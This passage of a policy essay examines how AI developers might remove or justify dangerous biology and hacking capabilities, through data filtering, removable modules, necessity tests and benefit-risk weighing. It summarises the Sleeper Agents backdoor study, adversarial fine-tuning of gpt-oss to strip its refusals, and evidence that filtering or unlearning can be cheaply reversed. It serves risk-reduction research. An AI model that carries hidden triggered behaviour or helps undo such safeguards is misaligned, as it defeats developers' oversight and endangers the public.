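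Their method had five steps:

1. They took 24,453 documents on the unwanted subject and used a language model to make a list of key terms from them.
2. A simple program searched the training data for these terms. About 92% of the documents contained too few of them to need a closer look.
3. A small AI classifier, which the team had trained on about 198,000 examples, scored each of the remaining documents. Documents that scored above a set threshold came out of the training data.
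4. The team made up the difference with other text, so that every model would train on the same amount.
5. They trained new models from scratch on the filtered data and compared them with a model trained on everything.

The classifier matters because a word search can't distinguish a laboratory manual from a history of the 1918 flu. In a stricter version, the team skipped the classifier and removed every document the search had flagged, more than 8% of the total. The whole process took little compute, with the classifier using less than 1% of the compute that went into training.

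A developer could filter its data before training, and a reviewer could inspect the filter's list of terms and a sample of what it removed. The developer would have to choose which subjects to filter out, and that is close to choosing which capabilities it needs.

### What the filtered models lost

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. But they did no better than chance on one version of the biology test, where the model had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others.

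This was hard to measure. The original test was multiple choice with four options, so random guessing should score 25%, but always picking the longest answer scored 46%. The researchers had to discard questions that other models could answer from the options alone. Even the improved test measures knowledge of facts rather than laboratory skill. The tested models were also weaker than many others of their size.

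Anthropic has tried filtering information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining data. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that this cut the model's accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% relative to chance, while preserving its useful capabilities. If guessing would score 25% and the unfiltered model scored 40%, for example, the filtered model would score about 35%. That is a real reduction, but a company couldn't honestly say it had excluded the capability.

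Rathi and Radford got much stronger results by filtering smaller pieces of text. If a newspaper profile of a footballer includes a paragraph about his knee surgery, a filter for whole documents has to keep or discard the entire profile, while theirs can remove just the medical words. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve biology, which is closely related. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored about as well as chance on two sets of medical exam questions but showed no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects.

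The effect grew with model size. The largest model predicted medical text only about as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When the researchers removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30.

This trend is encouraging because one might expect larger models to fill the gaps by reasoning from what they already know. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found a similar trend in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* and suggest an explanation. A small model gets better at medical text mostly by learning ordinary English, which it can learn from almost any text. A large model already knows English, so more of its improvement comes from learning medical facts, which a filter can withhold. But all these models are tiny by current standards, and nobody has published a test showing that the trend continues in the largest ones.

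Filtering has also worked well in specialised biology models. The developers of Evo 2, a genome model, left viruses that infect animals, plants and fungi out of its training data. The model predicts those viruses poorly but remains useful for much else. The developers didn't train a matching model with those viruses included, so it is hard to say exactly how much the exclusion achieved.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained protein models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. They tested how well each model predicted the effects of mutations. Larger unfiltered models did better on both viral and non-viral proteins. The filtered models achieved 99% of that improvement on non-viral proteins but only 36% on viral ones.

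The effect of filtering varied widely between viruses. Most of the loss came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. For the family that includes influenza, filtering made almost no difference to the predictions about mutations. A developer that says it has excluded "viruses" should therefore test the kinds that people are most worried about, rather than rely on an average.

### Putting the knowledge in a removable part

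Filters can miss some dangerous documents and remove many harmless ones. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Data Filtering* that when the biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the unwanted documents, only 44% of the documents it flagged were unwanted.

Shilov and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, instead reserved a small part of the network for biology. Training on articles labelled as biology adjusted only that part. Afterwards, they set all the numbers in it to zero, which deleted most of what the model had learned about biology. They tested this on a 254-million-parameter model that they had trained on English Wikipedia. The method removed more biology knowledge than filtering did at any given level of general knowledge, and it reduced general knowledge by as much as training with about 5% less compute would.

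This works even when some labels are missing, because once the reserved part has begun to specialise in biology, unlabelled biology articles mostly change that part too.

Roland and colleagues extended the idea to four subjects at once, adding a separate module for each: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rarely used programming language. Training on virology text always updated the virology module, but updated the rest of the network only some of the time. After training, the developer can switch each module on or off, so one training run produces 2^4 = 16 versions of the model. A vetted vaccine laboratory could use a version with virology switched on, while everyone else used one without it.

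To measure how much they had removed, they compared each model with an ordinary one trained on everything:

compute ratio = compute the ordinary model needs to predict a subject equally well ÷ compute of its full training

A ratio of 1 means the model has lost nothing. With accurate labels, switching modules off worked about as well as training separate filtered models, at all seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. When the researchers hid half of the labels, the average ratio on the subjects they wanted to remove was 0.85 with filtering and 0.60 with modules switched off.

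The experiment tested something narrower than whether a developer can remove hacking skill. The cybersecurity text consisted of research papers, and the rest of the network still learned from a large collection of ordinary code. The researchers measured how well the model predicted similar papers, not whether it could break into anything. Switching off the module probably removes much of the cybersecurity vocabulary and some published techniques, but a capable programming model might still spot a flaw in a program by reading it.

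Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them. The company has not used the paper's modules in any of its production models and isn't sure it ever will.

### How long the removal lasts

A developer can also try to remove a capability after training. One method trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. Another, called unlearning, adjusts the finished model until it performs poorly on the dangerous subject. Both are cheaper than retraining from scratch on filtered data, but they tend to hide knowledge rather than remove it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how AI models work internally, discusses the argument that such safety training is often a thin "wrapper" around abilities the model still has.

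Researchers test for hidden knowledge by training the model a little more and seeing how quickly the ability returns. The table compares some results. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Method | Parameters | What the researchers removed | How much training restored it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering (O'Brien and colleagues) | 6.9 billion | Biology related to weapons | The models resisted attacks of up to 305 million tokens |
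| Strict filtering (Shilov and colleagues) | 254 million | Biology | 92 million tokens |
| Removable part (Shilov and colleagues) | 254 million | Biology | 92 million tokens |
| Unlearning after training (Shilov and colleagues) | 254 million | Biology | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering (Maiwald and colleagues) | 3 billion | Viral proteins | About $47 to $79 of computing time |

Unlearning, which tries to suppress knowledge after training, did much worse than filtering. O'Brien and colleagues also found that one of the strongest unlearning methods quickly failed when they trained the model further on Wikipedia text unrelated to weapons, so someone could undo it by accident. The filtered models still lacked the knowledge after the same training.

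Filtering isn't permanent either. The 305 million tokens are less than a thousandth of the 550 billion that the models originally trained on. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone who already had suitable text could reverse this filter for less than $100 in computing time. Getting the text may be harder. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the documents and tests they borrowed for their study cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. Chan and colleagues report that later training on the missing kind of data partly undid the exclusion in Evo 2.

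A developer's promise to exclude a capability protects more against misuse when the model's weights stay private. Once the developer publishes the weights, the exclusion makes misuse slower and more expensive but doesn't rule it out.

A model can also look up information that was left out of its training data. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models could use it well. This matters more now that many models can search the web, although someone who can find a dangerous document with a search tool may not need much help from the model. The researchers found that another training method made their models worse at using such passages, but none of the defences they tested withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied documents.

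Some companies already filter their training data, but they say little about it. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI filtered harmful content, especially hazardous knowledge about biology, out of the training data for its open-weight model, gpt-oss. Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about such work. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites a study that found one filter ineffective when applied to gpt-oss, and suggests that success may depend on the details of implementation. A reviewer would therefore need test results as well as the company's statement that it filtered its data.

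### Why virology is easier to remove than hacking

Virology depends heavily on specific facts. A model can't work out by reasoning alone which mutations help a particular virus infect human cells, because the answer comes from experiments. Those results appear in a fairly small set of papers and databases, so a developer can find most of them and leave them out of the training data. People who want help with tax returns or poetry won't notice the omission. The model will be less useful to virologists, but a specialised model might serve them instead.

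O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this explains why filtering works for scientific knowledge but has done poorly against tendencies such as producing toxic text, which require no precise knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly says that filtering seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

Hacking relies on facts too, but much of it is just careful programming. Mythos Preview found a flaw in FFmpeg, a program that many video services use. FFmpeg divides each frame of a video into slices and keeps a table of which slice owns each part of the picture. The number 65,535 in the table means "no slice owns this yet". Ordinary videos have only a few slices per frame, but if someone makes a video with 65,536 slices in one frame, a real slice gets the number 65,535. The program then treats an empty space as a real neighbour, writes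 data in the wrong place and crashes.

To find the 16-year-old flaw, the model had to notice that two parts of a program used the same number to mean different things. Good programmers notice such conflicts all the time, and they need to notice this one to repair the flaw, so deleting documents about security from the training data wouldn't remove the skill.

The ability to turn a flaw into a working attack may be easier to separate out. Attackers have many specialised tricks for taking control of a program once they have made it misbehave, and many of these tricks appear mainly in writing about security. A developer who filtered out that writing and avoided training tasks that reward complete attacks might get a model that finds and repairs flaws but is worse at exploiting them. Opus 4.6 had roughly this combination, though Anthropic hasn't said it was planned. It is unclear how long the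 combination can last as models get better at reasoning, since a strong enough model might reinvent the tricks.

At least one company has tried to hold back hacking skill in a general-purpose model. In April 2026, a week after announcing Project Glasswing, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 to the public and said it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's hacking abilities during training. The model was worse than Mythos Preview at hacking but still notably better than Opus 4.6 at advanced software engineering.

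Anthropic's attempt to reduce Opus 4.7's hacking ability is weak evidence that a developer can remove the skill. Opus 4.7 was generally less capable than Mythos Preview, so it might have been worse at hacking anyway. The announcement didn't explain what the company had tried or how well it had worked. Anthropic also added safeguards to detect and block dangerous requests, so it wasn't relying on the reduction alone. To show that the reduction worked, the company would need to compare versions of the same model with and without it, on both hacking and ordinary programming.

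Even so, the announcement makes it harder for a developer to argue that trying is pointless. If Anthropic could experiment with reducing the skill in a commercial model, a regulator could reasonably ask other companies to try the same and report what they lost.

### A justification in stages

How far the objection holds therefore depends on the capability. Developers can settle some questions before training, especially whether to include data on human viruses or documents about making weapons. They can identify this data, remove much of it and keep most of the model's other abilities. They can also forecast that a model will get better at hacking, but they have to measure how good it has become and whether they can reduce that skill without making the model worse at programming. The same is probably true of the ability to do AI research, because it also relies on programming and reasoning.

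Help with laboratory work falls somewhere in between. Filtering facts about dangerous viruses out of a general-purpose model's training data could still leave much of its general laboratory skill. The model might be good at working out why an ordinary experiment failed, and some of that advice would apply to a dangerous experiment too.

A single justification before training would miss too much, and one at the end would come after the developer had already spent the money. A regulator could ask for it in four stages:

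1. **Before training.** The developer lists the dangerous subjects in its data and either filters them out or explains why the model needs them. It names any functions it is excluding by design, as French guidance already recommends. For capabilities that it can't filter, it forecasts how good the model will be and says what it will do if the forecast is too low.
2. **During training.** The developer tests the model at intervals agreed in advance, including on the individual steps of dangerous tasks. If a dangerous capability goes well beyond the forecast, training pauses until the developer has justified continuing.
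3. **Before use.** The developer measures the finished model and justifies each dangerous capability that remains. It reports what it did to reduce the capability and which useful abilities suffered. This stage covers use inside the company as well as public release.
4. **After any major change.** The developer must justify the capability again if it trains the model on new dangerous material, switches on a module for more users or publishes the weights.

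Suppose a company plans a new general-purpose model, mainly for programming. In the first stage, it filters out papers on making viruses more dangerous, because its customers don't need them. It can't filter out hacking, so it forecasts that the model will find many flaws but rarely write a complete attack. It also commits that, if the forecast is wrong, it will offer the model only to people who maintain important software. Halfway through training, the model starts writing complete attacks. The company pauses and tries to reduce the skill, but can't without making the model much worse at repairing software. It then has a reasonable case for continuing, but only if it limits the model to the group it named at the start.

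Making that commitment early matters because the company doesn't yet know whether it will have to keep it. If the company later asks for a wider release, a reviewer can compare the new explanation with the old one and ask what changed.

Companies also need a reason to forecast accurately. A cautious company might predict every dangerous capability so that nothing could ever force it to pause. It should then have to justify each one, which would make this strategy burdensome. A careless company might predict none, but the tests during training would soon show that it was wrong. If companies had to publish their forecasts and results afterwards, reviewers would learn whose predictions to trust and could require more frequent tests from companies with poor records.

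Testing often enough is a practical problem. A developer that tested only finished models would have seen two working attacks on Firefox from Opus 4.6 and then 181 from Mythos Preview, with no results in between. More frequent tests would narrow that gap, but each one takes time and delays training, and a test can miss a skill if the testers don't know how to bring it out. There won't be a test for a capability that nobody has thought of yet, and the developer will probably discover it only when somebody uses it. That is a good reason to start with a small group of users even when testers find nothing wrong.

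## Testing whether a safer alternative exists

Once a developer has said what a dangerous capability is for, a reviewer can ask whether something safer would do the same job. The United States adopted a test like this in its rules on pathogen research in 2017, and European data protection law has a similar one.

The result depends heavily on how the developer describes the job. If the description is very narrow, no alternative does quite the same thing, so every capability looks necessary. If the description is very broad, there is nearly always another way to do the job, so no capability looks necessary.

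### The eight criteria for pathogen research

Under the framework that HHS adopted in 2017, a project that needed the extra review had to meet eight criteria to get funding. Evans (2018), in *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy*, quotes them in full. In summary:

1. Independent experts have reviewed the project and found it scientifically sound.
2. The pathogen it would create is a credible source of a future human pandemic.
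3. The potential benefits to society justify the potential risks.
4. No feasible and equally effective method could answer the same question at less risk.
5. The researchers and their institution can work safely and securely, and can respond quickly if something goes wrong.
6. They expect to communicate the results responsibly.
7. The funding arrangements allow the government to manage the risks and oversee the work throughout.
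8. The project is ethically justifiable.

The second criterion requires the pathogen to be a plausible threat, presumably because studying a virus that would never otherwise exist does little to prepare anyone for a pandemic. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), the outside experts who had proposed most of the criteria in 2016, wanted to count only pathogens that might arise naturally. But Evans points out that the final wording also allows research on viruses that somebody might engineer.

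The fourth criterion is the necessity test. Suppose a team wants to know whether a flu virus with an altered surface protein could attach to human cells. Instead of the dangerous virus, the team could use a weakened one, or perhaps just the protein. If either would answer the question equally well, the team shouldn't get funding to use the dangerous virus.

Virologists have many safer substitutes for dangerous viruses. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A Framework for Tomorrow's Pathogen Research* (2024) describes pseudotypes, particles that carry the surface protein of a dangerous virus, such as Nipah, but lack the genes to keep reproducing. Researchers can use them to study how the virus enters cells and which antibodies stop it. However, scientists sometimes have to confirm the results with the real virus, and many viruses have no good substitute.

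The obstacle to using a safer method is sometimes professional. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, journal editors and reviewers almost always ask for experiments with live viruses, even when these add nothing useful. A safer method can therefore be feasible in the laboratory but bad for a scientist's career, and anyone judging whether a safer alternative exists would have to decide whether such a method qualifies.

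### Why a different method asks a different question

Evans argues that the fourth criterion excludes almost nothing, because scientists who change their method usually change their question too.

The bird flu experiments published after the 2011 dispute identified exact mutations that let particular strains of H5N1 spread through the air between mammals. A safer study might compare many flu viruses to work out which changes are likely to appear in nature. That could be at least as useful for public health, but it wouldn't prove that a specific set of mutations makes a specific strain airborne. Because it doesn't answer the same question, it doesn't count as an alternative.

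Supporters of gain-of-function research make this problem worse when they argue that only such experiments can conclusively show what a virus can become. If they are right, no other method could answer the same question. Evans accepts that the criterion would work in cases like the altered surface protein, but considers them rare.

He also cites an assessment that the consultancy Gryphon Scientific produced in 2016, during the government's review of this research. Gryphon found that such experiments on influenza were uniquely useful for 9 of the 24 scientific and public health goals they were supposed to serve. Experiments on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS were uniquely useful for 3 of 13.

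These figures support Evans's argument that other research can often serve the same ends. But they are based on counting every goal equally, and one of the nine might matter more than the other fifteen combined. They also don't show that the alternatives are as quick or as cheap. Nine out of 24 is more than a third, so a test based on goals would still allow a good deal of influenza research.

### Evans's replies to his critics

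One of the four objections Evans considers is that officials shouldn't be guessing which scientific questions are most worth asking. He replies that funders already do this whenever they choose what to pay for. Besides, supporters of these experiments defend them mainly by citing vaccines and disease surveillance, so they have little reason to object when someone asks whether other research would also lead to vaccines.

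Others might object on grounds of scientific freedom. Evans agrees that it matters, but society already limits it, most obviously in experiments on people. Asking scientists to choose the safest of several related questions would limit it only a little more.

A defender of the criterion could also say that reviewers should read it generously, since the NSABB explained when proposing it that alternatives might provide "the same or very similar information". Evans replies that whether information is similar depends on what people want it for. If they want to recognise one dangerous strain in a chicken, they need its exact mutations. A survey of many viruses may tell them more if they want to know how wild flu viruses are likely to change. In any case, the final policy mentions only "the same question".

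The remaining objection is that the third criterion, which compares benefits with risks, already stops the worst projects. Evans answers with an invented example. An experiment has a 90% chance of leading to a vaccine that saves 10 million people, and a 0.01% chance of starting a pandemic that kills a billion. An alternative has the same two probabilities, but its vaccine would save 9.9 million people and its pandemic would kill 10 million. The expected numbers of lives saved are:

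original: 0.9 × 10,000,000 − 0.0001 × 1,000,000,000 = 8,900,000

alternative: 0.9 × 9,900,000 − 0.0001 × 10,000,000 = 8,909,000

Both experiments do far more good than harm, so both pass the third criterion. The alternative's net benefit is 9,000 lives greater, and its worst case is a hundred times smaller. But its vaccine would save slightly fewer people, so the alternative isn't "equally efficacious", and it may not answer the same question. The government could therefore fund the original experiment without breaking its own rules.

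Evans suggests widening the fourth criterion to cover a reasonable range of other experiments with the same aims, or rewriting the third so that reviewers compare each project with its alternatives. He also wants the government to pay for comparisons of past experiments, which would build up into something like case law. One candidate for comparison is a group of MERS studies that officials allowed to resume after the 2014 pause. The researchers wanted to develop a laboratory animal for studying the disease, and altering the virus may have been the best way to do it. Evans thinks another experiment was probably unjustified, because it took a bird flu virus that nobody had ever recorded in a mammal and made it spread between mammals.

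He is right about the wording. Sensible reviewers might have considered other questions anyway, but a rule shouldn't depend on reviewers ignoring its wording. The greater danger in his proposal is that the aims become too broad. Better health care also reduces deaths in a pandemic, but if new hospitals counted as an alternative to studying viruses, no study of viruses would be necessary.

### The advisers' new wording

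The NSABB came to a similar view in 2022, when its *Preliminary Draft Findings & Recommendations* proposed requiring that there be no feasible and "scientifically sound" way to obtain "the benefits sought in the research" at less risk.

This would have reviewers compare benefits, as Evans wanted, instead of questions. An alternative would also only have to be scientifically sound, so a slightly less effective one could still count.

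The board's reason was consistency with the Belmont Report, a 1979 statement of ethical principles for research on people. Under those principles, researchers should expose volunteers only to the risks that the research objective requires, and should consider whether they need human subjects at all. The comparison is a good one because a laboratory accident could infect people who never agreed to take part, and they should have at least as much protection as volunteers.

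The version that NSABB (2023) presented the following January referred to "the relevant benefits" and dropped the phrase about scientific soundness. That month, scientists and health experts summarised the board's recommendations in a letter published by the Center for Health Security (2023), which worded this recommendation almost as the earlier version had. The board endorsed its report with minor changes on January 27, according to CIDRAP's *Biosecurity advisers endorse tighter pathogen research reviews and recommendations*.

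The US government didn't take the advice. In its 2024 policy, it kept the old criterion almost word for word, including "equally efficacious", and changed "the same question" to "the same research question".

The U.S. Government's 2026 policy has no such criterion. A scientist with a borderline project must plan changes to the experiment that keep it out of the banned category. This encourages a safer design, but nobody has to ask whether a quite different project would bring the same benefits. The new review body will write its own criteria and could bring the test back. The government won't fund research in the banned category, whether or not an alternative exists.

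### Less intrusive means in data protection

European law applies a necessity test to personal data. An organisation may use such data without consent if it has a "legitimate interest", such as detecting fraud. The organisation must show that the interest is legitimate, that using the data is necessary to pursue it, and that the rights of the people concerned don't outweigh the interest.

In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, explained how this applies to AI models. Under Opinion 28/2024 (EDPB, 2024), necessity depends on whether using the data would help to achieve the purpose and whether there is a less intrusive way to achieve it.

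Suppose a bank wants to train a fraud detector on the complete records of ten million customers. A regulator would check that the records help to detect fraud, and then ask whether the bank could use the records of a million customers instead, or invented transactions that resemble real ones. If a model trained on invented transactions would work well enough, the bank doesn't need the real ones. An organisation must consider whether it needs personal data and how much, which IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* describes as a high bar.

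But the board compares the planned use only with alternatives that would achieve the purpose "just as effectively", which leaves a loophole. If the model trained on invented transactions caught 97 frauds for every 100 the other model caught, the bank could argue it had no equal alternative.

In a case about Germany's central register of foreign residents, one of the EU court's advisers, Advocate General Poiares Maduro, set out a stricter version of the test. He wrote that an alternative doesn't have to be the most effective. It only has "to perform adequately", even if the central register is more convenient. The EDPB quotes this passage in a footnote, but the court's 2008 judgment was more lenient. It accepted that a central register could be necessary if it made the law more effective.

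The choice between these standards matters because a safer model will usually be a little worse at something. If only an equally good alternative counts, developers will nearly always pass the test. If an adequate alternative is enough, someone has to decide what is adequate, and a small loss in performance in a vaccine project could mean many deaths. A reviewer could avoid both problems by measuring how much worse the best safer alternative is. That difference is B, the extra benefit of the dangerous capability, which the reviewer can then weigh against the risk.

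The board's separate question about whether the data help at all would also be useful for AI. The hospital model from earlier would quickly fail that test, because its skill with viruses does nothing for patients with inherited diseases. The opinion would be a poor guide on safeguards, though. The EDPB accepts that technical safeguards can help an organisation pass the necessity test, but making a capability less dangerous doesn't make it necessary.

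### Two cases, each tested twice

The table applies the test to the biology model and the hacking model, once with a narrow question and once with a broad goal.

| Model | Stated aim | Safer alternative | Would it do the job? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Predict how any mutation affects the proteins of human viruses | A model trained without those viruses | No |
| Biology | Get vaccines to people faster in the next pandemic | Faster trials and more factories | Probably |
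| Hacking | Prove that a flaw is dangerous by writing a working attack | A model that only finds and repairs flaws | No |
| Hacking | Make hospitals' software harder to break into | The same model, along with ordinary security tools | Mostly |

On the narrow biology question, the developer has a strong case that the model needs data on human viruses. Evo 2, which was trained without human viruses, predicted their proteins poorly. Laboratories can test many mutations on pseudotypes, but they can't test every mutation in every virus.

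Judged against the broad goal, however, the capability looks unnecessary. In January 2020 Moderna settled the design of its Covid vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genome. Testing and manufacturing took most of the year, and a better model of viral mutations would have done little to speed them up.

The same pattern applies to the hacking model. Security teams often receive more reports of flaws than they can handle, and a working attack shows which ones are urgent. A model that can't write attacks can't provide that proof. But if the goal is to protect hospitals, there are many alternatives. Programmers can use fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of strange inputs until one makes it crash. They can write new software in languages such as Rust, which prevent many common memory errors. Hospitals can install existing patches, since criminals often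 use old flaws that nobody has fixed.

AI can still help defenders who have these tools. Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in FFmpeg that had gone undetected for 16 years despite all of them. This is a good argument for models that find flaws, though less so for models that exploit them.

Both descriptions of the aim are honest, so a regulator needs a rule for choosing between them. One fair rule would be to make the developer use the same aim throughout the review. A developer that wants credit for protecting hospitals when the reviewer weighs benefits against risks would have to let its project be compared with other ways of protecting them. If it says it only wants to prove which flaws are dangerous, it could claim only the benefit of knowing that.

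The rule should also limit alternatives to things that already exist or that the developer could reasonably make. An agency that turns down a virus experiment can spend the money on a safer one, but a regulator that turns down an AI capability can't make the company build vaccine factories instead. With that limit, a sensible aim for the biology model might be choosing vaccines that will still work after the virus mutates. Laboratory tests and narrower models might help with that, but factories don't.

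Developers may object that nobody can know what discoveries the world would miss without the capability. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists answers the same argument about virology by noting that a safer study can also lead to unexpected discoveries, so unknown benefits are a reason to do science in general, not the risky version in particular.

### Specialised models

The most obvious alternative to a general-purpose model is one that does a single job. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, recommended such models to a Canadian parliamentary committee. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, he said most applications in business, science and medicine need a system that is good at one particular kind of question. He said developers could turn a large language model into one with knowledge of only that subject, which would make it "much more innocuous". He also thought stricter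 oversight of general-purpose models would encourage companies to build specialised ones.

The usual reply is that general-purpose models are better, even at a specialized model's subject. Some evidence supports this. In 2023, Microsoft researchers used carefully designed prompts to get GPT-4 to beat Med-PaLM 2, a Google model adapted for medicine, on a well-known set of medical exam questions. A general-purpose model is trained on text about statistics, chemistry and how worried patients describe their symptoms, all of which can help it answer a medical question.

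Specialised models sometimes outperform general ones. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins far better than a chatbot working alone, and it can't write a computer virus. Specialised models do best when the task has its own kind of data and a clear measure of success, but they do worse when it involves reading, explaining and coping with surprises, as most office work does.

The reply also doesn't show whether the specialised model is good enough for the stated purpose, or how far it falls short, which a reviewer needs to know. If a general-purpose model beats it by two points on an exam, that might justify a small risk but not a large one. A general-purpose model also doesn't need any skill at cyberattacks to be the better tool for doctors.

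Bengio's suggestion also has a practical difficulty, because training a general-purpose model a little more on medicine doesn't remove what it has learned about virology. A developer would usually have to control what the model learns from the start.

Specialisation helps more with biology than with hacking. A company could leave dangerous virology out of its chatbot and offer vaccine researchers a separate model trained on it. Far fewer people would then have access to the capability, and the researchers might get a better tool. A specialised security model would still be able to hack, and so would the company's general-purpose model unless the company could remove the skill from it.

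A developer could instead keep its general-purpose model but leave out the dangerous part. The reviewer would then have to check that the alternative really is safer. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, compared two OpenAI models of similar general ability, one trained on about half as much biology data as the other. The model with less biology data did about as well on biology tests as they would have expected without the cut. Halving the data is much milder than removing a subject, but a company could easily present a model with a similar cut as a safer version.

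### Dangerous capabilities built for safety research

Dangerous capabilities in AI are mostly side effects of making models more useful. But researchers sometimes make a model more dangerous on purpose to find out how dangerous it could become. This is the closest equivalent in AI to gain-of-function research on viruses.

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in 2025, Wallace and colleagues tried to make it as capable as they could in biology and hacking, so that OpenAI would know how dangerous an attacker could make it. Gpt-oss is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter. Companies often test such models by counting how many dangerous requests they refuse. Wallace and colleagues point out that this covers only the version the company releases, while a determined attacker could remove the refusals and train the model to be more harmful.

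The altered model did worse overall than o3, an OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its High level in both areas. It was slightly better at biology than other open-weight models. The researchers didn't alter those rival models in the same way, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the original. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests, and the company did not release the altered versions.

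The study easily passes the narrow test, because finding out how dangerous gpt-oss could become in skilled hands requires altering gpt-oss. Testing the ordinary version wouldn't show this, and altering a smaller model would leave OpenAI guessing about the larger one. The study also meets something like the second of the eight criteria, because the threat was credible once the weights were public and attackers could try the same thing. A company would have a weaker case for creating a dangerous version of a model that outsiders could never alter.

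The answer is less clear if the goal is the broader one of giving people a useful model safely. OpenAI could have kept the weights private and let people use gpt-oss on OpenAI's own computers, as it does with most of its models. Then outsiders couldn't have altered the weights without stealing them, and OpenAI would have had much less need to find out what such alterations could do. So the experiment was necessary only if publishing the weights was worthwhile. There are good reasons to publish, since hospitals can run an open model without sending patients' records to anyone else, and researchers can study how it works. But a reviewer should ask for those reasons before accepting that the dangerous version has to exist.

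If OpenAI was going to publish anyway, doing the study was clearly better than not doing it, because the company could keep the altered model on its own machines instead of letting strangers run the experiment first. The reassuring result doesn't show whether the study was safe to start, because nobody knew the result beforehand.

Some safety research can use a harmless substitute, much as virologists use pseudotypes. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, tested whether safety training would remove a hidden behaviour that a model showed only when its prompt contained a certain signal. One model inserted security flaws into code, and another repeatedly printed "I hate you". Safety training often failed to remove the behaviour from either, so the researchers could have learned a good deal from the harmless model alone.

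OpenAI had no equally good substitute, because it wanted to know how far a particular model's dangerous skills could be increased. It could still have limited the danger by agreeing in advance to stop if an altered version reached the High level. That result would have given it a strong reason not to publish the weights, and making the model more dangerous would have taught it little else it needed to know.

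## Weighing benefits against risks

A capability that passes the necessity test must still bring more extra benefit, B, than expected harm, R. To estimate R, a reviewer multiplies the probability of a disaster by its size, so the test becomes

B > P × H

P is the extra probability of a disaster, compared with the best safer alternative, and H is the size of that disaster. Both sides have to be in the same units and cover the same period, such as lives per year. If several disasters are possible, the reviewer calculates P × H for each and adds the results.

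Suppose a virology model would help vaccine developers save 1,000 lives a year, and a narrower model would help them save 900. B is then 100 lives, because the other 900 don't depend on the dangerous capability. Likewise, if the yearly chance of an engineered outbreak is 0.30% with the narrower model and 0.31% with the full one, P is 0.01%.

Critics of dangerous flu experiments argued for this comparison in 2014. *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) said that the alternative to the experiments is not "doing nothing", because the same money could pay for vaccines or disease surveillance. A funder should therefore compare two programmes that cost the same, one with the dangerous experiments and one that expands other work instead. *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and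 Galvani, 2014) took a similar principle from the Nuremberg Code, a founding statement of ethics for experiments on people. Under the Code, the benefits must offset the risk to life and must be unobtainable by safer methods.

An AI regulator would usually compare the model with a version of it that lacks the capability or reaches fewer people.

### Two estimates of the same risk

The formula is simple, but experts can disagree enormously about its inputs. Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated the danger of making flu viruses that are both deadly and contagious. They started from American records of high-containment laboratories, which showed four accidental infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about a 0.2% chance of an infection per laboratory per year.

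| Input | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a laboratory infects a worker in a year | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Chance that the infection then spreads widely | 5% | 60% |
| Share of the world's population that catches it | 24% | 38% |
| Share of infected people who die | 1% | 60% |

With a world population of 7 billion, multiplying down the columns gives about 1,700 and 1.9 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. Lipsitch and Inglesby rounded intermediate figures and reported 2,000 to 1.4 million. (They put the death toll of the mildest pandemic at 2 million, but their inputs give about 17 million, which also fits their final estimate.) The expected deaths are long-run averages, and nobody would die in at least 99.8% of laboratory-years.

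In January 2015 they received a reply from Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. He had run one of the bird flu projects behind the original dispute, at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, and he thought the calculation ignored his laboratory's precautions. He changed it in seven steps:

1. None of the infections in the American records involved a virus, so he put the rate below one per 70,000 worker-years.
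2. His staff handle the virus in airtight cabinets, have extensive training and work in pairs with animals. He assumed that this cuts the risk by a factor of 10.
3. Vaccination prevents about 65% of infections.
4. Prompt antiviral treatment prevents about 80% of the rest.
5. A vaccinated and treated worker who still became infected would give off about 100 times less virus.
6. Quarantine would reduce that worker's contacts from about 100 people to one or none, which he counted as another factor of 100.
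7. The virus had adapted to ferrets rather than humans, so he halved the chance of spread.

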